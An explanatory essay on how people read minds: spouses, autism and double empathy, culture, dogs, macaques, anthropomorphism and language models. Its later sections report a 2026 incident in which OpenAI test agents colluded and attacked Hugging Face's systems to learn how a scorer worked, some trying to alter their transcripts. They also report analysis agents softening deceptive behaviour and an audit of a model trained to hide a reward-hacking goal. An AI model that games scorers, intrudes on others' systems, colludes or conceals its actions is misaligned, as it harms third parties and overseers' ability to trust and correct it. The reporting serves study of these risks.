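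Somebody guessing at random would get about three right. Imagining the partner's day made the average error reliably larger, though the drop in exact answers could be due to chance. Asking the partner helped a great deal, but only with the statements the couple had discussed. Even people who had asked about everything got fewer than half exactly right, because they had heard answers in words and had to turn them into numbers. Predictors in every group greatly overestimated how well they had done.

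This is consistent with people simulating each other. The predictors who chose their own strategy may already have been imagining themselves in their partner's place, in which case the instruction would only have told them to do more of it. But imagination can only draw on what the observer already knows, and these predictors needed information they didn't have.

Eyal and colleagues also explain why assuming that others think as we do can be useful. They cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had given their own. Married people tend to agree, so a spouse who tries hard to set their own opinions aside may discard good evidence. The assumption should cause more errors when the two people are different.

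### Milton's double empathy problem

Psychologists have long described autistic people as poor at working out what others think and feel. Ickes told Bye about studies in Ghent in which people diagnosed with Asperger's, now part of the autism spectrum, watched strangers talk and judged their thoughts and feelings somewhat less accurately than matched controls did. The gap narrowed when the conversation had a predictable structure, such as an interview or a game with rules.

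In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton argued that such findings show only one side of a mutual difficulty, which he called the *double empathy problem*. He holds that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, the cause is largely their different perspectives. Suppose an autistic man looks out of the window while a colleague is talking because he finds it easier to listen that way. If she thinks he is bored, she has misread him as badly as he has ever misread her, though hardly anyone would call her mistake a symptom.

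Milton cites a 2016 study by Sheppard and colleagues in which non-autistic viewers watched recordings of people reacting to an event and guessed what the event was. They did worse when the person was autistic, except when the event was a joke. This supports Milton's claim that non-autistic people also have trouble reading autistic people. But autistic people's reactions may be hard for anyone to read, and researchers would have to test autistic viewers as well to find out.

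### Triangles that coax and mock

Many studies of autism have used animated triangles descended from Heider and Simmel's film. Viewers say what the triangles are doing to each other, and researchers count an answer as good if it matches what the animator meant to show. Autistic viewers have tended to score lower. However, Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) point out in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* that the animators in those studies were not autistic.

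In *Interaction Takes Two* (2016), Edey, Cook and colleagues had autistic and non-autistic adults make the animations themselves. Each participant moved two triangles by hand to show, for example, one coaxing, mocking or surprising the other. Participants then watched animations made by both groups and tried to identify the mental state in each. The researchers knew the right answer because they had told the animator which word to act out.

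*Interaction takes two* found that non-autistic adults were better at reading animations by other non-autistic adults than animations by autistic adults. Schuster and colleagues add that the autistic participants struggled with the non-autistic animations, as in earlier studies. Each group therefore had difficulty reading the other, as Milton would expect, but the autistic participants did about equally well with animations by either group.

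The autistic participants also moved the triangles more jerkily than the non-autistic participants did, speeding up and slowing down more sharply, for all four mental states in the experiment. If observers interpret a movement by what they would be feeling if they moved that way, a non-autistic observer could easily mistake an autistic person's gentle coaxing for something rougher.

Schuster and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 adults in the UK and 48 in Japan, about half of them autistic in each country. Non-autistic adults in the UK again did worse with animations by autistic people, but the two groups in Japan showed no such difference. The researchers suspect that the task doesn't transfer well to Japan, perhaps because people there tend to express less of what they feel through movement. They doubt that Japanese autistic adults are unusually good at reading minds.

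The performance differences also appeared when the animations showed actions with no mental state to infer. Non-autistic observers may therefore have trouble recognising autistic people's movements in general, which is a smaller problem than failing to understand their minds.

### A story passed down a line

In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested communication between autistic and non-autistic adults with a version of the children's game Telephone. A researcher told a story to one person, who retold it to a second, and so on down the chain. *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions* reports that 72 adults took part in nine chains of eight, of which three were all-autistic, three non-autistic and three mixed. The autistic chains preserved as much of the story as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost details faster. People also reported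 better rapport in the single-group chains.

Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, then ran a much larger version with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. Each chain of six people passed on one fictional and one factual passage. This time the mixed chains did no worse than the matched ones. The scores for the fictional passage were about eight times as likely under a model that ignored the type of chain as under one that included it, and those for the factual passage were 125 times as likely. The autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than the non-autistic chains, but this result was borderline and the researchers had not predicted it. Rapport was highest in the non-autistic chains and about the same in the autistic and mixed ones.

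Crompton and colleagues suggest that the new sample was more varied, and that differences in age, gender or ethnicity may have hidden the effect of matching on autism. The earlier result seems at least as likely to be due to chance. If one person in a chain has a poor memory, everyone after them hears a worse story. The 2025 analysis allowed for differences between chains, but the 2020 analysis treated the 72 scores as independent. With three chains of each kind in the 2020 study, a couple of forgetful people in the mixed chains could have produced the effect.

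Passing on a story is very different from inferring a goal, because the listener hears the content in words and has to remember it. Somebody could accurately repeat that a character went to the market without knowing why. The task is more like asking one's partner for an opinion than watching a stranger's movements, so the 2025 result does not weaken Edey and colleagues' finding. It does count against the broader claim that people communicate better with others of the same kind.

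*All the workplace is a stage* (2026) acknowledges the criticism that research has failed to show smoother interaction within groups. It suggests this is because people whose minds work in atypical ways still judge conversations by the majority's norms, and strain to meet them even with each other. That may well be true in many offices, but a theory that predicts misunderstanding between the groups and can also explain it within them is very hard to refute. Schuster and colleagues report a similar complaint about the double empathy problem, that its predictions are too vague to test properly.

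### Unlike or merely unfamiliar

Edey and colleagues' result could mean that people simulate other minds, and that simulation fails when the other mind is too different. It could also reflect a lack of practice, since most non-autistic people have had much less practice with autistic people than with each other. An observer who relied entirely on what they had learned about people, without any simulation, would have the same difficulty.

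*The social self*, a 2026 review, describes an account of this second kind called "mind-space", in which people learn from experience how others' traits vary together and use that knowledge to infer what a particular person is thinking. Someone who has met few autistic people will have learned those relationships mostly from non-autistic people.

Either account can reproduce the pattern Edey and colleagues found, as an example with invented scores shows. Every observer starts with 50 points. In the likeness account, observers gain ten if the animator moves as they do and another ten if the animator is non-autistic, because those animations are clearer. In the familiarity account, observers gain 20 for movements they have seen often, and autistic observers lose ten because they find the task itself harder.

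| Observer and animator | Likeness account | Familiarity account | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic watching non-autistic | 50 + 10 + 10 | 50 + 20 | 70 |
| Non-autistic watching autistic | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Autistic watching non-autistic | 50 + 10 | 50 + 20 − 10 | 60 |
| Autistic watching autistic | 50 + 10 | 50 + 20 − 10 | 60 |

To separate the accounts, researchers need to change familiarity while likeness stays the same, or the reverse. They could show animations by autistic strangers to two groups of non-autistic adults, those who have lived or worked with autistic people for years and those who haven't. Long contact makes people familiar with autistic movement without making them autistic. However, parents of autistic children may resemble them in other ways, so a training experiment would separate familiarity from likeness better. Researchers could randomly assign non-autistic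 adults to watch autistic people's animations and learn the right answers, then test them on animations by new people. If training closed the gap, the result would count against pure simulation but not against Gordon's version, which allows for corrections.

The closest evidence on whether contact helps comes from a 1992 study by Stinson and Ickes, which found that male friends read each other's thoughts more accurately than male strangers did. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* reports that neither the friends' similar dispositions nor their more involved conversations explained this advantage. They seem to have done better because they knew more about each other's lives. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that accuracy tends to decline in long marriages, so contact doesn't always help.

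Ickes told Bye that training people with feedback on their guesses about one person raised their accuracy for that person by about 10% within a single session. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) say in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* that few other interventions have worked, and they call feedback only a possible exception.

General knowledge about a group can help too. When Hodges and Kezer asked 326 White American students to guess the thoughts of men who had grown up in the Middle East, the students whose guesses were more stereotypical were also more accurate. The researchers had expected stereotypes to mislead the students, but perhaps they helped because they were less negative than expected. An observer who relied only on simulation would not have used stereotypes.

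This evidence favours familiarity, but it mostly concerns thoughts that people were discussing aloud. Likeness may matter more when observers have only movement to go on. *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution* found that observers read triangle animations better when their own movements resembled the animator's. People within one group also differ in how they move, so this similarity can vary while familiarity with the group stays much the same. Crompton and colleagues also cite studies in which autistic and non-autistic observers each predicted their own group's actions better than the other group's. Lack of practice can't easily explain the autistic observers' results, since most autistic people see non-autistic people move every day.

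But everyone also gets a lot of practice with their own body. Schuster and colleagues describe evidence that people learn which of their own movements go with which states of mind, then use those associations to interpret others. Such an observer has learned the connections and is also using themselves as the model, so the two explanations partly overlap.

*Predicting Intentions of a Familiar Significant Other Beyond the Mirror Neuron System* compared the effects of likeness and familiarity by having 24 people infer the intentions of their partner, themselves and a stranger. They were right 91.2% of the time for their partner, 89.8% for themselves and 88.6% for the stranger. If only likeness mattered, people should have found themselves the easiest to read. But the difference between partner and self was not reliable, and the stranger was only slightly harder to read, so the experiment can't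 rule out much.

Which mistakes people make could be more revealing than how many they make. Suppose a non-autistic woman watches an autistic man's animation of coaxing and calls it mocking. If she is simulating, she should tend to choose the word she would have animated with similar movements. If she simply doesn't know how autistic people move, her mistakes should not lean towards her own style. Experiments in which the observers also make animations already collect the data needed to check this.

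### The lawyer who went on to court

Culture also affects how people explain each other's behaviour. In the 1984 study by Joan Miller that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans in Chicago and Hindus in Mysore, India, explained things that people they knew had done. American adults more often mentioned the person's character, and Indian adults more often mentioned duties, relationships and circumstances. In one story, a lawyer had a motorcycle accident, left his injured passenger at a hospital and went on to court. An American would typically call him irresponsible, while an Indian might point out that he had a duty to his client.

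An observer who thinks the lawyer is callous will expect him to neglect people again, whereas one who thinks he was torn between duties will expect him to stay at the hospital when no client is waiting. Yet both assume that he was trying to do something that mattered to him, and neither suspects that he chose what he himself thought was worst. So observers in both cultures seem to share the rough assumption that people pursue their goals, but differ in which goals they think are likely. Miller found little difference between the youngest children in the two countries and a growing one at older ages, which suggests that children learn their culture's preferred explanations as they grow up.

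In 2008, the anthropologists Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey discussed reports of Pacific communities where people say that nobody can know what is in another person's mind. If people there really did not infer each other's goals, doing so would be a local habit rather than a general human skill.

But what people say about other minds may differ from what they infer. In many places it is rude or presumptuous to state somebody else's motives. A man who declines to say why his neighbour is walking towards the trees with an axe probably still expects him to chop wood. Researchers who rely on interviews could mistake the man's politeness for a lack of any opinion.

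Tests that don't ask people to talk about minds would help here. Schuster and colleagues report that children in collectivist cultures, which put the group before the individual, come to understand false beliefs somewhat later than children in individualist ones. These cultural differences appear mainly in tests that ask for an explicit answer, and much less in indirect tests. The pattern fits the idea that cultures differ more in how people talk about minds than in whether they read them, though psychologists still disagree about how reliable the indirect tests are.

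## Dogs, macaques and AI systems: reading minds that are not human

Observers in Chicago and Mysore grow up with different customs but have the same kind of brain, which dogs, monkeys and AI systems lack. If people understand each other because their minds are alike, they should be much worse at reading these other minds, and when they misread them, they should tend to attribute human motives to them.

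### The guilty look

Many owners believe that their dog knows when it has misbehaved, because it lowers its head, avoids their eyes and slinks away. Horowitz (2009), in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"*, filmed 14 pet dogs to test this belief. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Then either the dog ate the treat or the experimenter removed it. Horowitz also varied what the owners believed had happened, so that some scolded a dog that had obeyed and others warmly greeted a dog that had not.

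| | Owner thinks the dog ate the treat | Owner thinks the dog obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Dog ate the treat | disobedient dog, scolding | disobedient dog, friendly greeting |
| Dog did not eat it | obedient dog, scolding | obedient dog, friendly greeting |

The look should appear mainly in the top row if it expresses guilt, and mainly in the left-hand column if it is a reaction to the owner. Dogs showed the look mainly when they were scolded, and those that had eaten the treat showed it no more than those that had not. Scolding had a stronger effect on the obedient dogs.

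Owners rarely have a chance to discover at home that scolding produces a dog's guilty look. A woman who finds a chewed shoe raises her voice, sees the look her anger has produced and concludes that the dog knows what it did. Suppose that a scolded dog gives the look eight times in ten, whether or not it chewed the shoe. If she was 70% sure that the dog was responsible before she saw the look, she should still be 70% sure afterwards.

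In 2012 the ethologist Julie Hecht and two colleagues published a later experiment that tested the owners directly. When the owners had only the dog's behaviour to go on, they could not tell whether it had eaten while they were away.

The guilty look is poor evidence of guilt, and it makes more sense as an attempt to placate an angry owner. But neither experiment shows that dogs never feel guilty. A dog might feel guilt and not show it, or show it in a way nobody has measured.

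### A monkey that seems to blow a kiss

Dog owners at least have years of practice. In *Experience-based human perception of facial expressions in Barbary macaques (Macaca sylvanus)*, Maréchal, Levy and colleagues (2017) compared people with very different amounts of experience with macaques. They showed 124 people 16 photographs of macaque faces and asked what state each monkey was in. Forty-four participants were experts who had worked with macaques for at least two months. The other 80 had little or no experience, and the researchers randomly chose 46 of them to study six labelled example pictures first.

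The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. The last column gives the percentage expected from guessing at random among the eight options.

| Face | Experts | Shown examples first | No preparation | Random clicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 22 | 52 | 61 | 75 |
| Distressed | 53 | 61 | 76 | 75 |
| Friendly | 64 | 67 | 77 | 75 |
| Neutral | 15 | 21 | 40 | 88 |

Maréchal and colleagues compared these scores with a chance level of 50%, which would suit a question with two possible answers. Measured against random clicking, the experts did better than chance on every expression. People with no preparation were no better than chance at recognising distressed and friendly faces.

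The most dangerous mistake is to see a threatening monkey as harmless. Experts mistook an aggressive face for a friendly or neutral one in 6.8% of their answers, compared with 20.7% for people who had seen the examples and 37.5% for those who had not. A macaque threatens by raising its eyebrows, staring and pushing its lips into a round shape. Maréchal often heard tourists in Morocco say that a monkey making this face was blowing them a kiss. They tended to make the face back, and the monkey then usually attacked them or left.

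The kiss is a clear case of projection, but the photographs support it less consistently. A distressed macaque draws back its lips and shows its teeth, which looks rather like a human smile. Anyone relying on that resemblance would call the face friendly. People with no preparation did so 22% of the time, but they called it aggressive 40% of the time. Since people also bare their teeth in anger, projection could explain either answer. To test it properly, researchers would first need to establish which human expression each photograph most resembles.

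Experience clearly helped people read macaques, even though it did not make them more similar to macaques. This supports the view that observers misread unfamiliar minds partly because they lack practice. People who choose to work with monkeys may already have been good at reading them, but the researchers assigned the example pictures at random, so earlier skill can't explain why the pictures helped. The pictures reliably improved people's judgements of distressed and neutral faces, but their effect on aggressive faces could have been due to chance.

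Even the experts mistook most of the friendly faces for distressed ones. One reason may be that macaques show friendliness by smacking their lips or chattering their teeth, movements a photograph can't capture. The answers counted as correct also came from specialists, including two of the researchers, so some of the experts' errors may be disagreements about the labels.

### When people see a human mind

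*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors that affect how readily people *anthropomorphise*, or attribute human characteristics to something that isn't human.

The first factor in anthropomorphism is how easily human knowledge comes to mind and seems to apply. People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they start from that, especially when something has a human feature. Epley said in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* that eyes or a voice can be enough to prompt this. The second factor is the wish to understand and predict things. *Making meaning by seeing human*, a chapter by Waytz, traces this idea to the psychologist Robert White's 1959 work on people's desire to deal effectively with their surroundings. The third is the need for company. Epley and colleagues therefore predict that lonely people will anthropomorphise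 more than people with plenty of friends.

The second factor explains why somebody might swear at a computer only when it crashes. In *Making sense by making sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) reported that people anthropomorphise unpredictable things more than predictable ones. A commenter in an online discussion of Armstrong's work similarly suggested that people simulate an agent when they face something complicated, and stop once they have found a mechanical explanation. This fits the example of Thor and lightning.

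Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), in *Social Cognition Unbound*, point out that attributing human states to something affects whether people hold it accountable or think it deserves moral concern. The theory explains when people make these attributions, not whether they are correct. A lonely owner may be more likely than a sociable one to say that her dog is sad, and she may be right.

Armstrong attributes such mistakes to the same empathy module that he thinks lets people read each other. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, he argues that weakening the module would make people see fewer motives in the weather and the stock market, but also make more mistakes about other people. Because the module evolved in humans, he expects that people and aliens would each assess the other's motives in ways the other thought wrong, no matter how much information they had.

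### Chases and chess

Yet people seem to understand some non-human goals easily. Anyone who sees a lion sprint towards an antelope knows the lion is trying to catch it, even without knowing what hunger is like for a lion. They can also predict that the lion will cut the corner when the antelope turns, much as infants expected a ball chasing another ball to take the shorter path.

Someone playing chess against a computer can reason in the same way. Suppose the program moves its knight to a square from which it could attack her king and queen together on its next move. She infers the threat from the rules, the position and the assumption that the program plays to win, so she moves her queen. She doesn't need to assume that the program feels nervous, proud or bored.

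Both observers use the teleological stance, which connects an action to a goal through the physical situation. It works well here because they can see the relevant constraints and have very few likely goals to choose from. Assuming competence is also reasonable, because natural selection has favoured lions that catch their prey, and programmers have tested chess programs by whether they win.

The same assumption misleads observers when the agent makes a mistake. In the first game of his 1997 match against IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov was baffled by one of its rook moves. He and his team reportedly concluded that it had calculated very far ahead. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later said that a bug had made it choose a move at random. Kasparov had overestimated the machine's skill rather than mistaken it for a human, as we would expect from someone who explains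 every move by the goal it serves.

Efficiency reasoning also helps little with the macaque's face. An observer can't work out from the surroundings how drawing back its lips would bring the monkey closer to food or safety. The expression works by affecting other macaques, and a person has to learn how it affects them. The dog's look is an intermediate case. Once Horowitz had separated the scolding from the misdeed, an observer could see, without guessing how a dog feels, that the look appeared when there was an angry owner to appease.

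So efficiency reasoning can work where projection fails, but mainly when the goal is a visible change in the world. It is a poor guide to feelings and to signals with a meaning of their own. The impossibility proof also still applies, because an anti-rational lion that hated catching antelopes would run exactly the same way.

### Machines that write like people

It is harder to say how well human empathy should work on language models than on lions or chess programs. Language models did not evolve as people did, so Armstrong's argument suggests that human empathy should misread them. But they learned to write from human text, and they produce the words people normally use to express what they think and want. A model could have learned to write "I'd love to help" from people who wanted to help, so the phrase, like the scolded dog's behaviour, could appear whether or not the model has any state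 that resembles that wish.

People also misjudge how accurate language models are. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to questions, along with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

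A long, fluent explanation from a person often suggests that they know the subject. It is much weaker evidence when it comes from a language model, which can produce one about almost anything. People make a related mistake when they generalise from one of a model's answers to another. Somebody who can solve a difficult physics problem can usually do simple arithmetic, but a model that can do the first may fail at the second. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how seeing a model's answer to one question changed their expectations about another. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to trust it with.

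These experiments concern what a model can do, and the correct answers were known. Researchers normally have no such answers to check against when they try to infer a model's goals. Investigators recently had to attempt this harder task after a serious incident.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings on 26 August. METR evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research studies how to keep them under control.

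The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the way the instructions require, so many agents had impossible tasks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (the program that marks the test) rather than by stealing the answers.

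They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. To study motives, they took 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and had other AI agents label the reason or reasons each one expressed.

| Reason expressed for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
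| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two figures are too close to show which motive mattered more. The conclusion depends more on a second classification, in which about 60% of the agents were labelled as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators wrote that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the labels carefully.

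They also had a simpler argument, which is another example of inverse planning. Many of the agents were already very confident that their task was impossible, and an agent that believes this has little reason to look for a solution.

The chains of thought were especially useful because the agents were wrong about the test. They had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. The investigators understand that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and received full marks. An observer who knew this, and assumed that the agents did too, would have seen them ignore an easy success and spend days on an attack, and might well have concluded that they wanted access to other people's computers for its own sake. The student who walked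 past one food truck to look for another raised the same problem, but the agents' chains of thought recorded their false belief.

There is some reason to take the written reasoning at face value. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. Many of the agents wanted to alter other parts of their transcripts, but they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning and seem to have assumed that the scorer would not look at it.

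The human-sounding language is harder to interpret, because generosity, calculation and a trained habit would all have produced much the same messages. Agents wrote of helping their "peers" and of acting for the "collective", which would look like altruism in a person, as would ending their own attempts at the test to get information for others, which some did. One of the agents that did so thought it had already spoiled its own chances and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." One researcher also noted that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases.

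Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. The investigators found that such remarks very rarely limited what the agents did. A few did make a difference, though, so the remarks were not simply another case of the dog's guilty look. For example, when one agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher for access to some data, another objected on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the idea.

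The investigators had so much material that they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say these analysis agents were often unreliable. The agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and the investigators worried that this made the attacking agents seem better than they were. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it. An observer with a mind similar to the one it is interpreting may understand that mind more easily, but may also accept its excuses too readily.

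The investigators therefore presented their answers as preliminary. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents most often joined to learn how the scorer worked, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The team could not run new tests on the main model involved, so it could not check whether the agents would still attack under different circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists other questions METR thinks a full inquiry should address, such as whether an agent would have done something worse under other conditions and whether particular training runs had reinforced its behaviour.

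### Looking inside

A chain of thought is still text that a model writes, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers can also examine the model's internals, the numbers that its network computes as it works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, which is how children learn to add at school but not how the model had done it.

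A model's internals can also reveal a plan before the model acts on it. When the same model wrote a rhyming couplet, the researchers found a signal for "rabbit" before the model began the line that would end with that word. When they suppressed the signal, the model wrote a line with a different ending. Behaviour alone would not have shown that the model had chosen the word in advance.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden goal. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then looked for anything wrong with the model. The three that could examine its internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with it, did not. This shows that extra access helps,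 but not how much of the benefit came from the internals and how much from the training data. The teams' conclusions could also be checked against a known answer, because the researchers had trained the objective into the model themselves.

Without such an answer, somebody still has to decide which internal signals count as wants. Suppose researchers find a signal h that has a certain strength for each action a, and discover that the system always takes the action for which h is strongest. They will probably call h the value that the system places on the action. They could also call h a measure of how much it dislikes the action, and conclude that it always chooses what it dislikes most. In symbols, with V standing for value:

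- if V(a) = h(a), the system picks the action with the highest V;
- if V(a) = −h(a), it picks the action with the lowest V.

The same wiring fits both descriptions. Suppressing the signal will change what the system does, but both descriptions predict that change. For the same reason, knowing Alice's complete algorithm did not settle what she wanted from her poker game.

A commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* thought this worry was exaggerated, arguing that people can learn what "motivation" means from examples, just as they learn what a doorknob is. Armstrong replied that doorknobs, unlike goals, exist in the world. The commenter then imagined a new factory worker whose colleague keeps saying that a machine is "flooping". After enough examples, the worker learns to recognise flooping, though nobody has defined it and some cases remain unclear. The commenter argued that aliens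 could learn what "wants to take a walk" means in the same way, and then what "want" means in general.

The commenter is probably right that labelled examples could teach an observer the human concept. But whoever labels them supplies the normative assumption, for instance by counting someone who says "I want to go for a walk" as wanting to go. Researchers could use such examples to train a program that looks for wants inside a language model, but they would have to assume that a pattern associated with wanting in people means the same thing in a machine.

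Almost everyone would accept that a model which plans for "rabbit" is aiming at the rhyme. The goal of the agents in the ExploitGym test is harder to identify. They may have wanted a high mark and been mistaken about how to get it, or they may have wanted to satisfy an examiner who did not exist. Developers who thought the mark was the goal might try to correct the agents' beliefs about the test, but agents that wanted an examiner's approval might keep looking for an examiner. By studying the agents' internals, developers could learn which of these things the agents represented and how each affected their choices. They would still need a view about what counts as a mistake before they could call one of them the goal and the other a mistaken belief about how to reach it.
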